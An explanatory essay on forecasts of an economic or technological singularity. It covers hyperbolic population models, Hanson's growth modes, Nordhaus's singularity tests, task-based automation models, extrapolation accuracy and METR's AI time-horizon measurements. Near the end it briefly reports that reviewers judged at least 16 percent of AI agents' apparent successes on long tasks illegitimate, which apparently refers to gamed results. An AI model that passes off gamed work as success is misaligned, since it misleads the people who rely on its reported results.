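The second test is more interesting because it doesn't rely on ancient growth rates. But it has only five cases, and they differ in more than size. Eurasia also had far more plants and animals that people could domesticate, which would produce much the same ranking. A very small group can lose skills when the few people who have them die, but that is little evidence of whether a billion people invent faster than half a billion.

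### Why the feedback broke

The Malthusian part of Kremer's model failed. As people became richer they had fewer children, a change that demographers call the demographic transition. According to Worldometer, the world average fell from about five births per woman in 1965 to 2.2 in 2025. Population is still rising because large generations are reaching childbearing age and people are living longer. Rhein-Zeitung's *Weltbevölkerungstag* reports that the UN expects population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

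The fuller version of Kremer's model allows for this, because population growth in it rises with income while people are poor and falls once they are rich. Technology can keep improving after that, but the gains raise incomes instead of adding inventors. Hyperbolic growth ended without famine or a shortage of land because better technology had sped up population growth only while people were poor.

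Sandberg describes a similar interpretation by the systems theorist Francis Heylighen, who thinks that families moved from having many children to investing heavily in a few. Better-educated children contribute more to technology, so the feedback could continue in another form. If so, its effects should now show up in output per person rather than in hyperbolic population growth.

In 2001, the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted curves to population, world output and stock-market indices, and predicted a singularity in about 2052, give or take ten years. They regarded the peak in population growth around 1970 as the start of a change of regime. However, their fits barely constrain the date. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, points out that Johansen and Sornette tried population singularities in 2030, 2040 and 2050,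 and could fit all three by changing the curve's exponent from 0.88 to 1.14.

Yakovenko replaces the infinity with a peak. In his formula, population follows a hyperbola toward 2030 but slows to a maximum of 8.23 billion people, then falls symmetrically. UN estimates passed 8.23 billion in 2025. Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which are slightly lower, but at the recent growth of about 70 million people a year, those would have passed his maximum at about the same time. The formula fits the past well, and its general premise is right, since growth must slow before it reaches infinity. But its symmetrical shape comes from a technique in quantum physics, and nothing about families or fertility requires the decline to mirror the rise.

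### Three speeds of growth

In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Robin Hanson instead fitted estimates of world output over two million years with three successive exponentials. Output doubled about every 224,000 years while people lived by hunting, about every 909 years once they farmed, and every 6.3 years in the industrial era.

The last figure corresponds to growth of almost 12 percent a year, which the world economy has never sustained. Hanson's fitted curve approaches that rate only eventually, because in his model industry took over from farming gradually. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, quotes rounder figures of 250,000, 900 and 15 years from Hanson's later work.

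On this account, growth stays at one rate for a very long time, jumps, and stays at the new rate, rather than speeding up steadily. Growth was about 246 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 144 times as fast under industry as under farming. Hanson calculates that a third jump of similar size would shorten the doubling time from 6.3 years to between nine and sixteen days. With the later figures, the same calculation gives three weeks to three months. Hutter reports that Hanson himself estimates an economy transformed by superhuman intelligence would double every month, or possibly every week.

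To estimate when the next jump might come, Hanson noted that output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each mode before the next one took over. That is about eight doublings, so at fifteen years each, the industrial mode would last a little over a century, and a successor could be due within the next hundred years. He called this only weak evidence, and it is, because two past jumps cannot show that a third is coming. The exponentials also include no mechanism that would cause one. Farming and steam power explain why growth jumped when it did, but a farmer in 1500 could not have known from the earlier jump what the next would require. Hanson's calculation is more useful as a warning that a jump to a doubling time of weeks would be in proportion to past jumps than as a forecast that it will happen.

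### A hyperbola with luck in it

Population growth is no longer accelerating, but the feedback from ideas might still show up in total output. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman of the foundation Open Philanthropy fitted a growth equation to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. He estimated the equation's exponent from the data and included random shocks, so that wars, plagues and lucky discoveries can push the economy off its path. Because of these shocks, the model gives a range of possible dates for the singularity.

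The best fit had an exponent φ of about 1.55, and the economy became infinite by 2047 in half of the simulated futures. Roodman took the result as a sign that growth driven by its own products is unstable, though he did not expect an infinite economy. When he let production use up natural resources, the simulated economy could collapse as well as explode.

He also tested the model on data it had not seen, by refitting it to the figures up to a given date and checking where the next figure fell within its range of forecasts. Growth was faster than the model predicted during the Industrial Revolution and slower in the past few decades. These misses came in runs, with several high ones followed by several low ones, although the model treats shocks in successive periods as independent. This suggests that something the model leaves out, such as the demographic transition, changed the growth rate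 for decades at a time.

On a smooth hyperbola, the growth rate is 1 divided by the product of (φ − 1) and the number of years left before the singularity. With an exponent φ of 1.55 and a singularity in 2047, output should have been growing roughly 6.5 percent a year in 2019, but it was growing about 3 percent. The median date thus assumes that growth will soon return to about the rate the hyperbola implies.

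### How good are the ancient figures?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel questioned the evidence for hyperbolic growth. There was no world census in 5000 BC, so estimates of early population are little better than informed guesses, and most estimates of early output are those guesses multiplied by an assumed income per person near subsistence. The reliable data cover a few centuries around the Industrial Revolution, when everybody agrees that growth accelerated. Garfinkel concluded that the data can't distinguish continuous hyperbolic growth from two or three separate accelerations with fairly steady growth in between.

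Worldometer puts world population at about 5 million in 8000 BC and 200 million in AD 1, but notes that other estimates for AD 1 are 300 million or even 600 million. If it was 200 million, growth averaged 0.046 percent a year before AD 1 and 0.054 percent from then until 1500, a slight acceleration. If it was 300 million, the growth rate roughly halved, and if it was 600 million, the population shrank. None of the three estimates comes close to the more than fourfold increase in the growth rate that von Foerster's formula requires between the two periods.

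If Kremer's simple model holds, dividing the growth rate by the population should always give about the same number.

| Period | Growth per year | Growth per year for each billion people |
|---|---|---|
| AD 1 to 1650 | 0.06% | 0.2% |
| 1650 to 1750 | 0.34% | 0.6% |
| 1750 to 1850 | 0.54% | 0.6% |
| 1850 to 1900 | 0.58% | 0.4% |
| 1900 to 1950 | 0.93% | 0.5% |
| 1960 | 1.9% | 0.6% |
| 2025 | 0.85% | 0.1% |

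The number is fairly steady for about three centuries. It was about a third as large before 1650, and by 2025 it had fallen to a sixth. The demographer Dalkhat Ediev told the Austrian press agency that von Foerster's model fits the data exceptionally well from 1600 to about the middle of the twentieth century, according to Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*. In the same article, the economist Javier Birchenall argues that the mistake was to treat a temporary demographic change as a timeless law, which Popper had warned against.

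Yakovenko's fits also have a break, which he dates to 1693. He finds ordinary exponential growth until about 3000 BC, with a doubling time of about 1,900 years. Growth then became slightly superexponential, but the curve that fits the data up to 1700 has its singularity in the year 3130. The curve for growth after the break has its singularity in 2030, so on these figures a forecast based on the earlier trend would have been about eleven centuries too late.

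Garfinkel's critique doesn't disprove hyperbolic growth. Yakovenko's middle period slightly supports it, since growth sped up then, before industry arrived, but this evidence relies on the kind of reconstructed figures that Garfinkel distrusts. There is also good reason to expect some feedback from population to ideas, regardless of the ancient data. But other influences seem to have outweighed this feedback between AD 1 and 1650.

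Kremer and Yakovenko explain the acceleration after the break around 1700 differently. In Kremer's model, it comes from the growing number of people with ideas. Yakovenko attributes it to coal and oil, and finds that the rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide from 1700 to 2000 was proportional to the growth in population. That correlation doesn't show that fuel caused the growth, because more people would burn more fuel in either case. If ideas were the cause, restoring the supply of inventors could restart the acceleration, but if cheap energy was the cause, more inventors would help only if they found another energy source as large.

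### What a new transition would need

If Kremer's feedback drove the long acceleration, the transition should come when extra output again produces extra inventors. Machines that do research are the obvious way this could happen. Rising capital could also help, since Sandberg describes a model in which investment and past ideas together produce a singularity with a fixed population, though neither would alone. The old predicted dates would not apply, because they assumed the feedback had never stopped. If Roodman's exponent held and growth began to accelerate again from 3 percent, it would reach infinity in about sixty years. It would take the first thirty of those years to reach 6 percent, so people would have decades of warning from rising growth rates.

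Hanson's modes would give much less warning. Suppose a new kind of economy starts at a thousandth of the size of the old one and doubles every two weeks. After ten weeks it is only about 3 percent as large as the old economy, but it overtakes it after about twenty. World output would look normal until a few months before the change, so forecasters would have to study the new technology itself.

If Garfinkel is right that history contains only a few separate accelerations, the record shows that growth can become far faster, but it contains no trend from which to predict another acceleration. Any argument for another would have to rest entirely on what AI or some other invention can do. None of the three accounts supports a single exponential running through all of history.

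## Would exponential computing speed up the economy?

Computing has become exponentially cheaper for more than a century, but economic growth has not sped up. American growth has stayed at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years, according to *AI and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026). People have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but their productivity has not risen in proportion.

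In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2015) works out when progress in computing alone would make a whole economy accelerate. He defines the Singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20 percent a year, a rate that would double output in less than four years.

### Can computing replace everything else?

Nordhaus's model has two inputs. One is information capital, such as computers and software, which improves quickly. The other, which he calls labor, stands for everything that grows slowly.

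The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how far firms switch to an input when it gets cheaper. If computing becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to labor, firms use about σ percent more of it per worker. If its relative price halves and the elasticity is 1.25, firms use 2.4 times as much computing per worker, so their spending on it rises by 19 percent relative to wages. With an elasticity of 0.5, they use only 1.4 times as much, and their relative spending falls by 29 percent. As computing gets cheaper, its share of spending therefore grows if the elasticity is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

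To see how much this matters, take an economy in which computers earn 3 percent of all income. If the amount of computing is multiplied by X and nothing else changes, the standard formula gives output, relative to its starting level, as

Y = (0.03X^ρ + 0.97)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes Y = X^0.03.

| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the computing | 1,000 times | 1 million times | 1 billion times |
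|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.23 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 1.25 | 1.09 | 1.5 | 6.3 | 192 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even infinite computing would raise output by only 3 percent, because the economy would still need people, energy and materials. If the elasticity is 1.25 instead, computing can take over more and more of the work, and output can grow without limit.

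Nordhaus's equation for growth shows why this leads to acceleration:

growth of output = α × (improvement in capital + growth in the amount of capital) + (1 − α) × growth of labor

Here α is capital's share of income. If capital gets 10 percent better each year, the improvement adds 3 percentage points to growth when α is 0.3 and 9 points when α is 0.9. Faster growth also gives people more to invest, and each dollar they invest buys better machines than the year before. Once α is close to 1, the growth rate itself eventually rises by about 10 percent a year. This is double exponential growth, the kind Kurzweil expects for computing, and it occurs even though innovation never speeds up. Nordhaus calls the growth unbounded, but output stays finite at every date.

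His simulation assumes a constant number of workers, capital that improves by 10 percent a year and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth "goes off the charts" after about 70 years. Owners of capital eventually receive nearly all income, but wages also rise rapidly, by 200 percent a year in year 80.

### Six tests

An economy on this path should show signs of it long before growth reaches 20 percent. Nordhaus looked for six of these signs in American data and changed some of the tests in a 2017 revision of the paper.

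| Sign of an approaching Singularity | 2015 draft | 2017 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution above 1 | not a test | ambiguous |
| Rising productivity growth | negative | negative |
| Rising share of income for capital | positive, about a century away | positive, about a century away |
| Ever faster fall in the price of capital goods | negative | dropped |
| Capital growing ever faster than output | negative | negative |
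| Rising share of information capital in all capital | positive, over a century away | positive, over a century away |
| Rising wage growth | negative | dropped |
| Hidden productivity gains outside the computer industry | discussed, but not a test | negative |

The dates for the two positive tests are extrapolations. Capital's share of income had risen by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000. At that pace it would reach 80 percent around 2100, the level at which simulated growth passes 20 percent a year. Software, research and other intellectual property grew from 2.8 percent of private capital in 1960 to 6.4 percent in 2012, but the share of private capital made up of computers and other information equipment fell after 1990.

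Dropping the wage test made sense, because a Singularity could arrive with wages rising or falling. Nordhaus also describes a version of the model in which computers completely replace unskilled workers, whose wages then fall along with the price of computing.

He also changed his mind about whether consumers could cause a Singularity. In 2015 he thought they could, by moving their spending toward fast-improving products. In the revision he points out that this could only raise growth to the rate of the fastest-improving industry, so a Singularity has to come from production. Data on American spending since 1929 suggest that consumers have moved slightly toward slower-improving products, which slowed the growth of consumption by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

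The version published in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* in 2021 also concludes that the Singularity is not near. Nordhaus calls this conclusion tentative and offers the tests for early warning.

In *Failed Singularity Model* on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson praised the 2015 draft for setting a good standard and asked whether anyone could find a simple singularity model that fit the data better. A participant in the 2021 forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* preferred not to trust Nordhaus's tests over Roodman's hyperbola, because the tests use a fairly small amount of short-term data and a model with stronger assumptions.

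Economists criticize Kurzweil for assuming that the causes of a trend will stay the same, and the same objection applies to Nordhaus's projections, which extend a trend for a century. Nordhaus writes that there is no reason for the elasticity to be constant, and an AI that could do new kinds of work would probably raise it. His tests are good evidence that no takeoff had begun by 2015, but much weaker evidence about whether one will have begun by 2060.

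### Weak links

The elasticity was the most important of the tests, but Nordhaus could not tell whether it was above or below 1. Later estimates are mostly below 1. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) cite a literature review with a mean of 0.3 and newer studies with estimates of 0.4 to 0.7. As a check, they note that computers' share of American business income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent. Businesses use vastly more computing than in 2000 but spend a smaller share of their income on it, as would happen with an elasticity below 1.

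In Nordhaus's model, that would rule out a Singularity, but the model treats labor as a single input. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones instead divided production into tasks, which machines take over one at a time. They found that the remaining tasks can hold back growth, and that growth can still explode if AI automates all the work of producing goods and ideas.

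Jones and Tonetti build on this. A machine can completely replace a person within a task, but tasks are poor substitutes for each other, so a surplus of one does little to make up for a shortage of another. They call the scarce tasks weak links. Jones gives radiologists as an example in his slides for a 2026 talk. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them, and they earn more, because the job involves much besides reading scans.

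Jones also calculates that infinite software would make Americans only 2 percent richer, since software is 2 percent of output. This rule of thumb depends on the elasticity. With a starting share of 2 percent, the formula above gives his answer if the elasticity is 0.5, but a gain of 20 percent if it is 0.9. His calculation is also based on software doing a fixed set of tasks. Software that could do the work of lawyers or engineers would no longer be confined to 2 percent of the economy.

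The history of automation suggests that this second point matters most. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, the country would have lost 87 percent of its growth in total factor productivity between 1950 and 2023. This is the growth in output that added labor and capital do not account for. They used ChatGPT's research tool to find out which tasks businesses had automated and when, a measurement they call "heroic", so the exact percentage deserves little weight. But the reasoning is sound. If machines only get better at what they already do, the tasks they can't do limit the gains, and most growth comes from giving machines new things to do.

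This could also explain the steady 2 percent growth. Jones and Tonetti describe work by Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu (2024) in which automating more tasks raises capital's share of income, while better machines lower it by making the automated tasks cheap. When these effects balance, growth is steady and exponential even as machines take over more of the economy.

In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, that balance eventually fails, because automation produces ideas that lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, American growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060. This partly answers Hanson's request, since growth can explode even though tasks are poor substitutes for one another, but only when machines take over the last weak links.

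Some readers think even the fast scenario, in which growth reaches 13 percent by 2040, is too slow. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, predicts at least 30 percent, expecting automation to happen sooner. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the gap between the two groups to how seriously they take bottlenecks. They disagree less about the end point. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the economic literature, conclude that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically. The dispute is over when machines will be able to do the last tasks, which a chart of computing prices does not show.

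### Kurzweil's growth forecast

Kurzweil rarely put numbers on economic growth, but he did in the January 2001 version of *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. Policy makers then regarded 3.5 percent a year as the fastest growth that would not cause inflation, but Kurzweil argued that the economy "wants" to grow faster. He expected recessions to be shallow and short, and the underlying growth rate to continue "at a double exponential rate."

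In *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, checked these statements against what followed. It found that growth exceeded 3.5 percent in only two years between 2002 and 2024: 2004, during the housing boom, and 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. The deepest recession since the Great Depression came between those two years. Kurzweil left the key paragraph out of later reprints.

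Growth fell short even though the Federal Reserve kept interest rates near zero for most of the period from 2009 to 2021. This weakens a defense he could offer, that he described what the economy was capable of and cautious central bankers held it back.

In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil acknowledges that measured productivity growth has slowed since the 1990s and calls the slowdown a great economic mystery. His main explanation is that official output figures leave out the value of digital products, many of which are free. When MIT bought an IBM computer for $3.1 million in 1963, about $30 million in 2023 prices, the whole sum counted as economic activity. A smartphone is hundreds of thousands of times more powerful but counts for only a few hundred dollars.

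Valuing today's computing power at past prices overstates its economic benefit. At the 1963 price of computing, a single phone would be worth several trillion dollars, more than anyone would pay. People value each further increase in computing power less than the one before. Government statisticians also adjust computer prices for quality, so real output already includes part of the improvement.

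Kurzweil's better argument is based on the time Americans spend on social media, which he values at over $1 trillion a year, compared with $36 billion of advertising revenue in the official figures. His estimate equals about 5 percent of American output in 2019. Even if we accept it, and assume that this value built up from nothing over 15 years, it would have added about 0.3 percentage points to annual growth.

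Nordhaus made similar estimates in 2015 and got far smaller numbers, but he made two arithmetic mistakes. He assumed that 245 million adults each spent half an hour a day online for personal purposes, and that this time was worth $9 an hour more to them than whatever it replaced. He put the total at $135 billion, or 0.04 percentage points of growth a year, but his assumptions give about $400 billion, or 0.1 points. He also assumed that statisticians underestimate progress in consumer information technology, which is about 2.5 percent of the economy, by 10 percent a year. He said this would hide 0.025 points of growth, but the correct figure is 0.25.

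With the arithmetic corrected, Nordhaus's two estimates add up to about a third of a percentage point a year, close to what Kurzweil's trillion dollars implies. That is a substantial omission when productivity is growing by 1 or 2 percent a year, but adding it would not raise the growth of the past two decades to what Kurzweil expected, and it does not get larger each year as a double exponential would. Earlier statisticians also missed much of the value of indoor plumbing, anesthetics and antibiotics, so correcting the whole record might not make recent growth look any faster relative to earlier growth.

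### The tests in 2026

Changes in measurement can still alter headline growth figures. In November 2026 the US government raised its estimate of annualized third-quarter growth from 3.4 percent to 4.3 percent. The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) reports that the change came largely from new figures for software prices.

Growth of 4.3 percent is fast by Kurzweil's old standard. But quarterly growth varies a lot, and Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reports that it was only 0.2 percent at the end of 2025. FAI fitted a simple statistical model to growth since late 2020 to see what would count as a break with the past. A single quarter at 10 percent would be far outside the normal range, but one at 5 percent would not.

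Productivity is a better guide. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives preliminary official figures for output per hour in American business, which rose 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. It has grown 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5 percent a year between 2007 and 2019. Nordhaus's most important negative test has therefore turned weakly positive. AI can't explain all of the faster growth, which began three years before ChatGPT came out.

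In the same figures, labor's share of output was 53.0 percent, the lowest since records began in 1947. That leaves 47 percent for capital and other income. At Nordhaus's rate of almost half a point a year, that share would take another 70 years to reach 80 percent, so by this test the Singularity is still near the end of the century. Real hourly pay rose just 1.0 percent over the year, with no sign of the wage explosion in his simulation. The rise in capital's share doesn't show that the elasticity is above 1, because in Jones and Tonetti's model automating more tasks also raises capital's share.

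AI is improving much faster than the 10 percent a year that Nordhaus assumed for capital. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Answering PhD-level science questions with 75 percent accuracy cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025, and within eighteen months the cost had fallen to 0.04 cents. Better chips account for only a small part of this drop, since a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing each year. Most of the rest presumably comes from better models and software.

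A price that falls 13-fold a year falls a millionfold in less than five and a half years. If the amount of computing in the earlier table grew a millionfold in that time, output would rise more than sixfold with an elasticity of 1.25, but by 3 percent with an elasticity of 0.5. Even with growth this fast, the effect on the economy depends on the elasticity.

For AI alone, the elasticity may now be above 1. *Measuring the AI Economy*, a 2026 paper from the Bank of Canada, estimates that American spending on computing for AI grew by over 140 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, while AI output, adjusted for quality, grew by over 2,000 percent. Spending thus multiplied by about 2.4 each year and output by about 21, so the price of a unit of AI output fell roughly ninefold. If the lower price were the only cause of this growth, the elasticity of demand would be about 1.4.

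It probably wasn't the only cause. Models also learned to do new things, and AI companies buy computing power years before they expect to earn the money back. A new product's share of income also has to rise at first, because it starts at zero. Computers' share rose in the 1990s too, before it began to fall.

### The pace of organisations

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan give a different reason to expect gradual change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI improves. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. If they are right, the open-ended tasks will be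 the weak links.

New technologies can take decades to change the economy. Jones notes that electricity and computers each took about 50 years, and that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 race between driverless vehicles.

Slow organisational change delays the gains from AI but, unlike a weak link, does not cap them. Suppose that making full use of AI would double a country's output. If firms took 30 years to reorganise around it, growth would be about 2.3 percentage points higher during that time, which would roughly double the historical rate. If they took five years, growth would be about 15 points higher, close to Nordhaus's threshold of 20 percent.

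The historical delays may also be a poor guide to AI. A factory owner who bought electric motors had to redesign the building and retrain the staff before the motors paid off. An AI that could do a whole job might fit into a firm much as a new employee does, and new firms would have no old routines to change. This argument applies only to an AI that needs little supervision, and the chasm that Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe is a reason to doubt that AI will soon do open-ended work that way.

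## When can an exponential trend be extrapolated?

Nobody has a theory that predicts when machines will be able to do open-ended work. Forecasters often extrapolate instead, projecting a past trend into the future. Extrapolation doesn't require knowing what causes the trend, and researchers have measured how well it works.

### Forecasting the past

To test a forecasting rule, you can choose a past year, make a forecast using only the data available then, and compare it with what happened. Béla Nagy and colleagues did this in 2013 with six rules and the costs of 62 technologies. The two rules that did best were a general form of Moore's law, which continues an exponential fall in cost over time, and Wright's law, which ties the fall in cost to total production, as Theodore Wright did for airplanes. They report in their abstract, quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), that Wright's law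 gave the best forecasts but Moore's law was "not far behind".

A follow-up study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found that Wright's law was only slightly more accurate than Moore's law. When one rule's forecast was too high, the other's usually was too. A forecaster who uses only the date and ignores production therefore usually loses little accuracy. The two rules suggest different causes of progress, but because they perform so similarly, an accurate forecast is weak evidence for either cause.

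The most detailed test is in Farmer and Lafond's *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015). They collected cost records for 66 products, including transistors, solar panels, plastics, milk and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They then made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years by starting from the latest price and continuing the average yearly change of the previous five years.

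In their model, the logarithm of cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock. Shocks are permanent, so a lucky year lowers every later price. In the simplest version, the typical squared error of a forecast is roughly proportional to

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the size of the yearly shocks, τ (tau) is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from misjudging the slope, and it takes over once the forecast reaches further ahead than the record reaches back.

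The actual squared errors were about twice as large as this formula predicts, because a good year tends to follow another good year. After Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the model matched the errors well over almost the whole 20 years. The table applies the corrected formula to transistors and solar panels, using the full records from their data, which cover 38 and 34 years respectively. About a third of forecasts should miss by more than the errors shown.

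| Years ahead | Transistor cost, typical error | Same error in years | Solar panel cost, typical error | Same error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 times | 2.3 | 2.1 times | 7 |
| 20 | 6.1 times | 3.6 | 3.2 times | 12 |
| 40 | 20 times | 6 | 6.9 times | 19 |

Transistor costs are harder to forecast than solar costs, but the date when they will reach a given level is easier to forecast because they halve about every 1.4 years. This helps Kurzweil, whose main interest is in dates. In 2005 he published a forecast for 2045, 40 years ahead, which is twice the longest period that Farmer and Lafond tested. If the transistor figures apply to his curve and the trend holds, a typical error would be about six years.

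The test is biased toward extrapolation. Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 technologies by looking at their whole records, so they left out cases such as nuclear power, whose cost rose. A forecaster at the time could not have known which trends would last. Even so, costs fell slightly more slowly than predicted at horizons beyond about 11 years. This counts against assuming that progress in general speeds up, although Farmer and Lafond note that computing has grown faster than exponentially over long periods.

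By the end of 2025, Kurzweil's formula was about 330 times too high for the average AI chip. If he had held the doubling time at its value for 2000, the forecast would have been about 23 times too high. Based on the transistor figures, a typical forecast is off by a factor of about nine after 26 years, so an exponential with a fixed doubling time would have done somewhat worse than usual. Most of his error beyond a typical miss came from assuming that the doubling time would keep shrinking.

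### The ceiling that early data can't show

If growth is logistic, as Modis expects, an exponential forecast will be nearly right at first and then increasingly too high. Once growth has reached a fraction s of its ceiling, the exponential that matched it at the start is too high by a factor of

1/(1 − s)

| Share of the ceiling reached | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential is too high by | 1% | 11% | 100% | 900% |
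| Growth rate compared with the start | 99% | 90% | 50% | 10% |

Logistic growth takes only about 3.2 of its original doubling times to go from a tenth of its ceiling to half of it. With a doubling time of two years, an exponential forecast that is 11 percent too high, an error that noisy data could hide, becomes 100 percent too high in a little over six years. Forecasters can also watch the growth rate, but they would have to measure it precisely to notice that it had fallen by a tenth.

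The AI researcher Walsh (2016) argues in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that an AI could improve itself forever and still never pass a certain level of intelligence. If the first improvement adds 50 percent to its intelligence and each later one adds half as much as the one before, its intelligence never reaches twice the starting level. Walsh expected AI to surpass humans within 30 or 40 years, but without runaway growth.

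His example shows that endless improvement doesn't guarantee endless growth, but he gives no evidence that AI's gains halve in this way. The logistic curve has a similar weakness as a forecast. Everyone agrees that growth must stop somewhere, but this only affects a predicted date if the ceiling is low enough to slow growth before then. Kurzweil also expects each technology to level off, but he expects the next one to continue the trend.

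Early data can't settle this dispute, which may be why it has lasted so long. Fisher and Severini list the expected path of technology among the questions on which believers and skeptics disagree for nontechnical reasons.

### Why a tenfold error moves the date so little

Forecasting an event from a curve also requires choosing the level at which the event is supposed to happen. Kurzweil uses the price-performance of computing as the curve and the computing power of a human brain as the level. He says even a tenfold error in his estimate of the brain's computing power would change the date by only a few years.

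The arithmetic is right. If the estimate is wrong by some factor, then

change in the date = doubling time × log₂(factor)

A tenfold error shifts the predicted date by 3.3 doublings, since 2^3.3 is about 10. That is 3.3 years at one doubling a year, or 5.6 years at the recent pace of AI chips, which is one doubling every 1.7 years. A millionfold error shifts the date by only about 20 doublings.

The doubling time matters far more. If the level is 30 doublings away, changing the doubling time from 1 year to 1.7 years delays the event by 21 years.

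The argument also assumes that computing power is the right measure. A machine that needs ten times as much computing power as expected will arrive a few years late, but no number of doublings will be enough if it needs something that computing power doesn't supply. Walsh, adapting an example from Vinge, writes that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. In 2011 a Japanese supercomputer called K passed 10¹⁶ calculations per second, Kurzweil's 2005 estimate for a human brain, but nobody had the software to make it think like a person.

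Cheaper computing later helped make better software possible, so the measure had some relevance. But a forecaster also needs evidence about how computing power turns into ability. Measuring ability directly, as METR has tried to do, would avoid that problem.

### How long a task can an AI complete?

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled professionals on tasks in programming, machine learning and computer security. They then gave the same tasks to AI models and fitted a curve showing how each model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The length at which a model succeeds half the time is its 50 percent time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

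Kwa and colleagues found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If the trend continued and applied to real work, AI would be able to do many software tasks that take people a month within five years. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that the horizon for 80 percent success doubled at the same rate but was much shorter. Models took 14 months, or two doublings, to go from 50 to 80 percent success on tasks of the same length.

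The doubling time has since become shorter. METR (2026) expanded its task set in January 2026 and again got a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period. But Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had already estimated about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's corrected figure for models since 2023 is 129 days (95 percent confidence interval 104 to 158).

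METR released another update in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold at the original pace.

### What the horizon measures

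Farmer and Lafond say that finding a unit that keeps its meaning over time is a common problem in forecasting technology. A kilowatt-hour is a good unit, while a television set is a poor one because televisions keep getting better. METR's unit is an hour of human work, and its meaning seems to vary. When Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, they found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

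Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially. But they estimated each model's ability the way exam designers estimate a student's, and this measure rose almost in line with the logarithm of METR's horizon, so ability on this scale has grown roughly linearly. As with chess ratings, the same progress can look linear or exponential depending on the scale. The horizon is still useful because employers care how long a task would take a person, but its exponential growth doesn't show that intelligence grows exponentially.

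The rate of growth is more certain than the level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis with different assumptions about how long people need for the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but a plausible error in the human times would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. By the formula above, that is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at 129 days each. However, METR may have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time itself. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

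Single results for the best models are much less certain. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, a difference equal to 16 months of growth at the trend since 2023. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few remained that could show its limits. METR warned in a May 2026 notice in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Metavert adds that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16 percent of apparent successes illegitimate, so the longest horizons may be too high.

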